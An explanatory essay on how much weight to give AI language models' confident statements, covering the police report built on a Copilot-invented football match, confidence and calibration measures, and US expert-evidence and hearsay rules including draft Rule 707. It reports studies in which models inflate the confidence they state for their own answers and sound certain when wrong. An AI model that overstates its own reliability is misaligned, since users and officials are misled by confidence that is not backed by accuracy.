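# Should confident AI statements be treated like expert testimony?

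## How confidence is expressed and measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on these models, and their answers tend to sound equally fluent and confident whether they are right or wrong. Judges, regulators, the people who train and approve models, and ordinary users have to decide how much weight to give that confidence. Courts have long had a similar problem with expert witnesses, who speak with authority on matters a jury can't check.

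In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England wrote a report on the risks of an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds. The report said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, wrote that someone at the force had traced the claim to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI for the report. He later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

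The West Ham sentence did not cause the ban on Maccabi's fans. The advisory group had settled that advice on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. But the chair had said the group would use the report to consider the matter afresh, and had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Nor was the phantom match the only problem. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traced some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam to a Copilot query, and found that senior officers had gone on to repeat them. (In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating several people's conduct, including a staff member's alleged use of inaccurate AI searches. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.)

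How much weight can we give a model's confident statement, and are the tests that courts apply to experts the right way to find out?

### Witnesses, admissibility and weight

A fact witness reports what they perceived, such as seeing a man set fire to a flag. An expert witness gives an opinion based on special knowledge, such as how many officers a crowd of a given size needs, and may do so about events they never saw. Cross-examiners challenge a fact witness's eyesight, memory and honesty, and an expert's training and method.

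The sentence about West Ham reads like a fact witness's report. But Copilot had not observed a match, so any reliability the sentence had must have come from how the system turns text into answers. That is one reason people compare AI systems with experts.

Courts also separate admissibility from weight. The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all. For expert testimony in US federal courts, Rule 702 sets the conditions. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much it should count, and admissible evidence may still deserve very little.

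No judge screened the evidence before it reached the advisory group. The police force's own intelligence structure was about the closest thing to such a check, but Cooke found that some of the material in the police report had never passed through it. The group received what the police wrote directly and had only the text to assess it by.

### Three places to look for a model's confidence

People can gauge a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words, a number it states on request, or the wording of its answer.

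The probabilities come first in the machinery. At each step a model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Multiple-choice questions give a clean reading. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D and divided each by the total of the four. For B, that gives:

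$$\text{share of B} = \frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B}) + P(\text{C}) + P(\text{D})}$$

The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and that share is its confidence. If B gets the largest share, 0.85, the model's answer is B, with a confidence of 85%.

Confidence is harder to measure in free prose. A tester can average the probabilities of all the words in an answer, but stock phrases score high because they are common, whether or not they are true. Terranova and colleagues think the average reflects fluency more than confidence. Most users can't see these probabilities, since the companies that sell access to the leading models often withhold them. One way around this is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer comes up, but this costs ten times as much.

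A less demanding method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "73%". But that number is also generated text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". They are promoting a rival class of model that their company builds, and their point is less conclusive than they suggest, because further training can bring stated confidence into line with measured accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note from earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

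Still, Terranova and colleagues found that the stated numbers clustered on multiples of five. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's, and asked each time for a confidence percentage. On average, the models gave 18 points more when the answer was presented as their own. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct, so the stated confidence depended at least partly on something else.

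Most people see an AI's confidence only in its wording, such as "definitely", "I think" or "it may be". Testers have to turn these phrases into numbers to compare them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3, using either hand-written rules or a second model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversions from a meta-analysis of the values people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

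However, assigning a single value to each phrase oversimplifies how people interpret confidence. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence they heard in each of 80 AI answers. The gap between the two marks averaged 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most assured phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

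Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree badly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person described pieces and an AI system picked them out. The token probabilities behind the picks averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the picks were right. When the researchers separately asked for odds across the candidate pieces, the replies were much closer to the real success rate. Terranova and colleagues found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where token probabilities matched accuracy best and stated percentages worst. A model's confidence can therefore be stated only for a particular measure and kind of task.

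### Why a plain statement sounds sure

The West Ham sentence contained no "certainly". It contained no "probably" either. (Cooke quotes the sentence as the police wrote it, so a hedge in Copilot's own answer could have dropped out on the way.)

Linguists treat a hedge as a device for lowering the speaker's commitment to a claim. Leaving hedges out should therefore signal full commitment, and people do seem to hear it that way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's reply: "I'm certain it's…", "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" or a bare "It's…". Participants had to choose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or bare, and chose to look the answer up about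 90% of the time when it was hedged.

The sample was small, and people had little knowledge of their own about the questions to set against the agent's. The experiment also measured reliance, which isn't quite the same as how sure the agent sounded. But a later study, which shares an author, Kaitlyn Zhou, with the first, had similar results. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, though bilingual participants did so a little less in German and French than in English.

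AI models usually state their answers without marking how confident they are. When not prompted to express certainty, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 used a confidence marker in only 5% of answers. A test that scored only answers containing "certain" would miss nearly everything such a model asserts.

Specific details, like emphasis, can make a statement sound confident. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his own study and reading in the summary that the study had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory. He comments that a figure like that makes a sentence feel checked. A date and a named opponent probably have the same effect in a statement about a football fixture.

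### Calibration and discrimination

Once confidence is a number, there are two quite different things to ask of it.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Of all the claims a calibrated model makes at 80%, 80% are true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more say:

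$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The first bin is off by 15 percentage points and the second by 0. Weighting each bin by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

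Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every right answer came with higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model above scores about 0.58.

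The Brier score mixes the two. With $f_i$ as the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared miss:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the score sharply. Stating 50% confidence every time gives a score of 0.25.

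A model that gets 70% of its answers right and attaches "70%" to each one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers all carry the same number. Someone with 1,000 of its answers knows that about 300 are wrong, but not which ones. If the model is right 95% of the time on history and 45% on law, and the test set was half of each, "70%" is still perfectly calibrated on average but badly misleads anyone who asks only about law.

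The opposite failure, poor calibration with good separation of right and wrong answers, is easier to correct. A model might say 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, again with 70% right overall. It is badly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.271 is worse than the 0.21 of the model that always says 70%. Yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so anyone who knew the pattern could treat 95% as "wrong". A tester can repair calibration without changing the model by relabelling the numbers, but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence.

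### The same word from two models

Most confident statements express their confidence in words. The most convenient measure for these is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a given expression accompanies right answers than wrong ones.

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{says "certain"} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{says "certain"} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A labels 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones "certain". Model B uses that label for 60% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones.

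| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with "certain" | 630 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
| Wrong answers with "certain" | 240 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 12 |
| Share right when it says "certain" | 72.4% | 96.6% |
| Share right when it doesn't | 53.8% | 49.6% |

Before either model says how sure it is, the odds that an answer is right are 700 to 300, or 2.33 to 1. Hearing "certain" multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. For Model A they creep up to 2.63 to 1, which is 72.4%, barely better than the 70% a listener would have assumed anyway. For Model B they jump to 28 to 1, or 96.6%. The two models are equally accurate and use the same word, and it deserves almost no weight from A and a great deal from B. Nothing in the word tells a listener which model is speaking. That takes a count of each model's past answers, right and wrong, on questions where someone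 already knew the truth. (Eyewitness researchers do much the same sum for human witnesses.)

The ratio is also easier than the percentage to apply to a new set of questions. Suppose both models face harder questions and each gets only 400 of 1,000 right, but each still says "certain" for the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. "Certain" would then mean a 43% chance of being right from Model A and an 89% chance from Model B. Those shares could easily change, since a model may well keep saying "certain" just as often on questions it can't answer reliably, and only a test on the harder questions would show whether it does.

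## The case for the expert-evidence test

Jurors can't tally how often a model's "certain" answers have been wrong, but a judge can require the side relying on the model to do so. US courts already ask something similar of human experts. The simplest proposal for AI extends this practice by having judges screen a machine's conclusion whenever they would screen the same conclusion from an expert.

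### Why a missing expert shouldn't lower the bar

Courts let ordinary witnesses testify and leave the jury to decide whom to believe. They are stricter with experts, who speak on subjects the jury knows little about and tend to impress people. Language models also speak on subjects their users know little about, and they too tend to impress people. But a human expert testifies under oath, has a reputation to lose and has to answer the other side's questions. These constraints don't apply to a model, so the case for screening its conclusions is stronger.

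Suppose a toxicologist wants to tell a jury that a certain dose of a drug would have killed a man of the victim's weight. The judge would first ask how she knows. Now suppose the prosecutor gets the same sentence from a chatbot and has a paralegal read it to the jury. It would be odd for the judge to ask fewer questions in the second case, when nobody in the room can explain or defend the claim.

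The federal rules don't clearly prevent a party from avoiding reliability review by offering AI output without an expert. If an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, the judge examines the AI under Rule 702 along with the rest of the expert's method. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes two ways to offer AI output without an expert, and it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies to either. A party can file a written certificate under Rule 902(13) that an electronic process produced the record. Or it can call whoever ran the software, such as the operator of a facial recognition system who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how it works. The committee wrote that "it cannot be that a proponent can evade the reliability requirements" this way, and the American College of Trial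 Lawyers endorsed a new rule for the same reason.

This argument covers only conclusions that would count as expert opinion if a person gave them. Copilot's sentence about West Ham probably wouldn't, because it reads like a fact witness's report. Much of what people ask chatbots is similarly factual, such as who played whom or what a study found. Even if the expert test worked perfectly, other rules would have to cover confident errors in those answers.

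### From Frye to Rule 702

The test judges now apply to expert evidence took a century to develop, and much of that development concerned how little weight to give an expert's own assurance.

In 1923, lawyers for James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify about a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the decision. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before an expert can testify from it. This rule is fairly easy for a judge to apply, since it mostly means finding out what the specialists think. But it shuts out sound new methods and lets in bad old ones that a whole profession believes in. It would also help little with a language model. Specialists generally accept that models answer many questions well and sometimes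 make things up, but that doesn't settle whether a jury should hear a particular answer.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects, and their experts had reanalysed earlier studies to support the claim. The Court told trial judges to examine for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is sound. It suggested asking whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges can give some of these questions more weight than others. For AI, the error rate is the most useful because a tester can measure it without understanding how the model works.

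*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is the most relevant case on confident statements. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions. It held that no rule requires a judge to admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only by the expert's own assertion. The experts may well have been sincere and confident, but their confidence did not show that the mouse studies applied to Joiner.

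A model's "certainly" comes from the same process as the claim it accompanies, so it isn't evidence for that claim unless someone has checked how often the model is right when it expresses certainty.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert. A passenger had died after a minivan's tyre blew out, and an experienced tyre analyst blamed a defect. He looked and felt for four signs that the owner had run the tyre underinflated or overloaded, and blamed a defect if he found fewer than two. He found traces of all four on this tyre, but decided they were too slight to count. The Court held that the trial judge could exclude his opinion, and that an expert who draws on experience must be as rigorous in court as a good practitioner is at work. A software vendor therefore can't avoid the test by calling its product engineering rather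 than science.

The rule-makers wrote the substance of these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000. The party offering an expert has to show that the testimony:

- will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one)
- rests on enough facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

In practice, many courts treated these conditions as questions of weight, so they let the expert testify and left the jury to decide whether the method worked. The rule was amended in 2023, partly in response, to state the standard of proof in its text. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets all four conditions. In their note to the amendment, the rule-makers also told forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and so open to error.

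Under the expert-evidence test, the side that wants to use a conclusion has to show that it is reliable, and a witness's confidence is not enough to show this. The rule had to be amended to remind judges of what it already required, so hopes for what the same test would achieve with AI should be modest.

### Applying the four conditions to a model's answer

Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the committee an example at its May 2026 meeting. Software that merely copies a phone's contents may not need an expert to introduce it. But if someone puts those contents into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool is doing an expert's work.

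Suppose a prosecutor gives a language model 40,000 messages from a seized phone and gets the answer that one contact "was clearly directing the group". What would it take for that answer to pass the expert-evidence test?

The easiest condition to meet is that the evidence must help the jury. Jurors will not read 40,000 messages, so a sound analysis of them would be useful. If there were only 20, they could read the messages themselves, and the model would add little except the appearance of authority.

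For a human analyst, "sufficient facts or data" mostly means the material she examined, but for a model it also includes the text it learned from. The prosecutor would have to show that the model processed the messages. If the collection is too large for the model to take in at once, the software around it may pass along only extracts picked out by a search. If those extracts left out the messages in which the supposed leader takes orders from someone else, the model's answer rests on too little data. The training text matters too, because a model that has seen little of the slang in these messages could misread a joke as an instruction.

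The third condition, reliable principles and methods, is much harder to meet. A human analyst can explain that she noted who gave instructions, who reported back and who handled the money. A language model will write an equally good description if the prosecutor asks, but that description is also generated text and may not match the computation that led to the answer. We do know that the model repeatedly predicts the next token, but that isn't a recognised method for finding ringleaders.

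So the prosecutor would need a validation study, a test of the model on cases where the answer is known. Say investigators have 200 closed cases in which they established who was in charge, and the model names the right person in 160 of them. That gives an error rate of 20%. Rule 702 sets no maximum, so the judge would have to decide whether one wrong name in five is acceptable in a criminal trial. (The phrase "more likely than not" doesn't settle this. It describes how convinced the judge must be that the method is reliable. It doesn't mean that a method passes if it is right 51% of the time.)

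Finally, the prosecutor must show that the method was reliably applied to this case. The study is good evidence only if the prosecutor used the version of the model that the study tested, with similar instructions and messages. Companies replace their models every few months, so a study of last year's version may not apply to this year's. It would also help to know that the model gives the same name when asked again.

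The last condition also applies to the word "clearly". Suppose that in the validation study the model used the word in 150 of its 160 right answers and 30 of its 40 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9375 / 0.75, or 1.25. Answers with "clearly" are right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. The judge could reasonably let the jury hear the name and the error rate but exclude the word "clearly".

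This is a lot of work for one answer, and a party without much money may not be able to do it. For a specialised product that many courts use, the developer could pay for a single study and spread the cost. For a general chatbot that someone has asked an unusual question, there will often be no suitable study, and the court would exclude the answer, which supporters of the test would call the right result.

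### How draft Rule 707 stalled

The advisory committee agreed in November 2024 to develop a rule along these lines. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave software that draws conclusions about DNA samples as an example of what the rule might cover. The committee wrote a separate Rule 707 rather than amending Rule 702, partly because it had just amended that rule.

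In June 2025 the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, voted to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," said Judge Jesse Furman, the advisory committee's chair.

According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the text published that August covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that Rule 702 would govern if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft made an exception for the output of "simple scientific instruments".

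Lawyers didn't much like the draft rule, but about half of those who sent written comments by the February deadline wanted some version of it. Five witnesses spoke at the first hearing, on 15 January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes the mood as sceptical. The second hearing, two weeks later, brought the most extensive opposition up to then, though Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism constructive. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

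The committee met on 7 May 2026 to consider three revised versions, which differed mainly in what they required of an expert. The first required an expert to show the judge that the AI was reliable. The third also required an expert at trial, so that someone could always be cross-examined. Members preferred the second, a compromise. It ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but the judge may rely on other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The draft's explanatory note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies as examples of such proof.

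The draft rule covers evidence presented without an expert, but it still calls for an expert to satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps in a written statement. The jury might then see the AI's output without any expert taking the stand.

The revised draft also replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exception for simple instruments and required the party to give the other side reasonable notice. It exempted facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could seriously dispute them. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps on this basis.

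The committee unanimously chose to consult technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn before any further round of public comment on this version. A federal evidence rule must pass through the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so delays add up. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect, if it ever did.

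The autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Deepfakes come under a separate draft rule because the problem there is whether a recording is genuine, whereas Rule 707 deals with output that everyone agrees came from AI. Rule 707's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. It cites worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

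The proposed rule's slow progress is weak evidence about whether the underlying argument is right. The Justice Department mainly argues that judges can already handle AI evidence under existing rules, a view compatible with agreeing that AI conclusions need screening. Other critics accept that a rule would be useful but think this one is badly designed.

### Objections to the design

The most common complaint was about the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which urged the committee to reject the rule, looked up "machine" in a law dictionary and pointed out that, taken literally, the words cover a computer printout.

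That is true, but the August draft also applied only where Rule 702 would govern the same content coming from a witness. Somebody who reads an email aloud isn't giving an expert opinion, so a printed email would have fallen outside the rule. The vague wording could still have caused many pointless arguments. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice appears to have influenced the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her phrase has the advantage of describing what the rule is meant to address, which is a machine drawing an inference.

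The committee chose the term "artificial intelligence" and took its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans set. This may not be much narrower, since a satnav that predicts an arrival time seems to fit. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, observed that the department uses a different definition and that many tools already common in court combine AI with other technology. She also thought the exemption for indisputable facts was too subjective to protect established tools. Roth expected courts to agree on which tools qualify after some initial uncertainty. Definitions of AI tend to go out of date, so a rule based mainly on whether the output is an expert-style conclusion would probably last longer than one based on the technology.

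Another objection is that the four conditions were written for people. In the packet that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for the January hearing, one commenter complained that the draft would force readers to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and asked for a rule written specifically for them. The law firm BLB&G (2026) also warned that a rule too close to the existing ones might miss problems specific to AI.

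There is something to this. Applying the conditions to the phone messages took a fair amount of interpretation, especially in deciding what a language model's "method" is. Rule 702 also begins by asking whether the witness is qualified, by training or experience for example, and draft Rule 707 has no counterpart. (High scores on general benchmarks might look like a model's qualifications. They would tell the judge about as much as a good degree does, which is something, but not whether this opinion is sound.)

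The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, wanted to keep the shared standard because parties will often present AI output through an expert, and Rule 702 then applies anyway. If Rule 707 had its own requirements, the test for the same output would depend on whether an expert presented it. Parties would pick whichever test was easier, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. The revised draft addresses part of the complaint by stating the conditions in neutral terms, without mentioning an expert's knowledge or opinion. The explanatory note covers what those conditions require of an AI system by listing things for the judge to consider.

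Some AI systems, including every large language model, give answers that nobody can explain. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and no one can tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. If the rule required an explanation to establish reliability, it would in effect ban evidence from all these systems.

The committee wrote in its draft note that if no one can explain an AI system's process, the judge should in most cases find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But it added that an expert can testify about how the developers trained the system, and the party can show a low error rate, for example with validation studies. This seems reasonable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body, and they had good evidence that it relieved pain. Experienced human experts can't always fully explain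 their judgments either, although Rule 702 does expect them to say how their experience led to the conclusion.

A low error rate is hard to establish for a language model because error rates are specific to a task. A DNA program does one job, and its developer can test it on that job. The same chatbot may interpret phone messages for one party, estimate lost profits for another and assess a signature for a third. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A language model can therefore meet the test only one task at a time, and no study will cover most of the questions people ask it.

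The committee had the most trouble settling the objection that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might lead to more such evidence, by showing lawyers who had never considered doing without an expert how to do so. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) applauded the goals of Rule 707 but argued that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

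Roth replied in her comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". If she is right, the rule adds a hurdle where there may be none now. The revised draft also makes the supposed shortcut unattractive. The committee itself says a party will ordinarily find the reliability standards impossible to meet without an expert. A party that has to hire one anyway saves little by not calling them to testify.

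Having the expert testify at trial might still help, because a good lawyer could bring out the 40 wrong names in front of the jury on cross-examination. If the expert has only satisfied the judge, the jury may get the model's fluent answer with no one to question about it. Lawyers for Civil Justice asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, written for the October meeting, whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The committee conceded in its draft note that this is a concern, and suggested that the other side could bring its own expert, present contrary data or show that the system had contradicted itself. It also suggested that the judge could warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable.

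These remedies put the work on the party that didn't choose to use the AI, and a criminal defendant may have neither the money for an expert nor access to the system. The third version of the draft, which always required an expert at trial, would have avoided this problem. But it would have made Rule 707 almost redundant, because every case would then have come under Rule 702.

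## The case for hearsay rules, machine rules or existing law

The expert-evidence test leaves out much of what chatbots produce, including plain factual claims like Copilot's sentence about West Ham. It also depends on a judge recognising that a machine has done an expert's job. Some lawyers would put AI statements under the hearsay rules instead. Others want safeguards designed for machines, and the US Justice Department argues that judges can already handle the problem.

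### Treating a chatbot as an absent speaker

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks US evidence law is mostly adequate for AI but has one serious gap. He writes in his abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit.

Ordinary witnesses can generally report what they saw, and the officer saw the answer on a screen. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the defence could have objected that it was hearsay. Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the trial, offered as proof of what it asserts. "Dave told me the defendant did it" is hearsay if the prosecutor wants the jury to believe Dave, but not if the prosecutor only wants to show that Dave was awake at the time.

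Courts distrust hearsay because the jury never sees anyone question the person who made the original statement. That person might have misperceived or misremembered the event, spoken unclearly or lied. Lawyers call these the hearsay dangers.

Under the federal definition, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so ChatGPT's conclusion isn't hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to AI. The dangers aren't quite the same, since Copilot didn't watch any match and can make one up without meaning to deceive anyone. But the jury is in much the same position as it was with Dave, because it has a claim from a source that nobody can put in the witness box.

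Unlike the expert test, this approach would cover the West Ham sentence. A party that offered the sentence in court to prove the match took place would need either a hearsay exception or better evidence, such as the club's fixture list. Anyone who looked for that evidence would have found that there was no match. Better evidence is often easy to find for claims of this kind, and a rule that leads people to look for it would catch many errors without the need to measure the model's error rate.

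Bellin's proposal would still admit some AI statements. The federal rules contain nearly thirty hearsay exceptions, mostly for statements whose circumstances make them more trustworthy. One covers "excited utterances", on the theory that someone still in shock from a car crash hasn't had time to make up a story. Others cover a dying person's account of what is killing them and routine business records.

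A blog post from Pace Haub Law objects that most of these hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. The exceptions for excited utterances and dying declarations, for example, don't fit an AI system, because it can't be startled and doesn't face death.

That leaves mainly the residual exception, for statements that fit none of the others. The judge must find that the statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is better evidence than anything else the party could reasonably get. A judge deciding whether to trust the chatbot that named a ringleader from 40,000 phone messages would want to know how often it had been right in similar cases, so the prosecutor would need much the same validation study as under the expert test. For conclusions like this one, Bellin's proposal would mainly change the default, so that the judge would exclude the answer unless the prosecutor could justify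 it.

The advisory committee's more basic objection is that the hearsay rule generally doesn't apply to machines because nobody can cross-examine a machine. Robert Friedman, a lawyer at King & Spalding, cited this objection in his submission for the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026). The hearsay rule exists partly to get speakers into court. A prosecutor who can't use a person's statement second-hand has a reason to call that person as a witness, but no prosecutor can call ChatGPT.

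The hearsay rule could still be useful for AI statements even though nobody can cross-examine an AI. The rule already applies to statements by people who have since died, and excluding those statements gives lawyers a reason to find other evidence. But the usual remedy, calling the speaker to testify, would be unavailable for AI, so admitting a statement would depend almost entirely on exceptions that lawmakers wrote with people in mind.

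Parties could also get around a wider definition. Experts can base an opinion on hearsay that the jury couldn't hear directly, if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. Christina Cambo, a Florida defence lawyer who asked the committee whether the hearsay rules should count AI as a speaker, warned that a radiologist could bring in a diagnostic tool's conclusions this way. Friedman expected some parties to present AI output as routine business records.

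In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), Mark Abramowitz, who litigates product-liability cases, gave an example of how such records could mislead. Drug companies are considering using AI to answer and classify calls about side effects. If the system files chest pain under heartburn, the company's records will contain fewer warnings than the company received, and the employee who prints them out won't know why.

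### Rules designed for machines

Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts "shoehorn" machine evidence into categories that don't suit it. They treat it as hearsay, as a physical object like a knife, or as part of a human expert's method. Roth thinks a jury relying on a machine's output needs some way to judge the machine's credibility, as it would a person's.

She describes "black box dangers" that parallel the hearsay dangers. A machine's output may be false because of how people designed the machine, unclear to its readers, or the result of bad analysis. In a notorious example of the first danger, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

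Roth's proposed safeguards go well beyond a judge's decision on admissibility. They include standards for building and operating the machine, access to it before trial, instructions to the jury and, in some cases, a requirement of supporting evidence. Lawyers could also impeach a machine, which means attacking its credibility as they would a witness's. Suppose the defence ran the phone messages through the same model twenty more times and got a different name in six of them. The jury would learn more from that than from the software operator's testimony.

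Cross-examination has never been a good test of some sources of evidence. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with statements by absent people and information from animals. A lawyer can't question a sniffer dog, but can ask how often it has picked out luggage with no drugs in it.

By November 2025 Roth was asking for less. According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), she called draft Rule 707 a good rule and accepted that the access and discovery conditions she first proposed belonged outside the evidence rules. But she still wanted judges to consider whether independent researchers had validated a tool and could get a licence to test it. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department objected that this would count against the government's proprietary software. Roth replied that it would do so only if the owners kept refusing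 licences to everyone outside law enforcement.

The two also disagreed about which machines should be exempt from scrutiny. The published draft exempted "simple scientific instruments" because the committee didn't want hearings about thermometers. Roth feared that companies would pass off complicated software as "simple math". She preferred to rely on judicial notice, the existing rule for facts beyond dispute. Shapiro asked whether that would cover DNA software that courts had admitted in hundreds of cases, and Roth thought it wouldn't. She seems right, since courts could admit a faulty program hundreds of times without discovering the fault.

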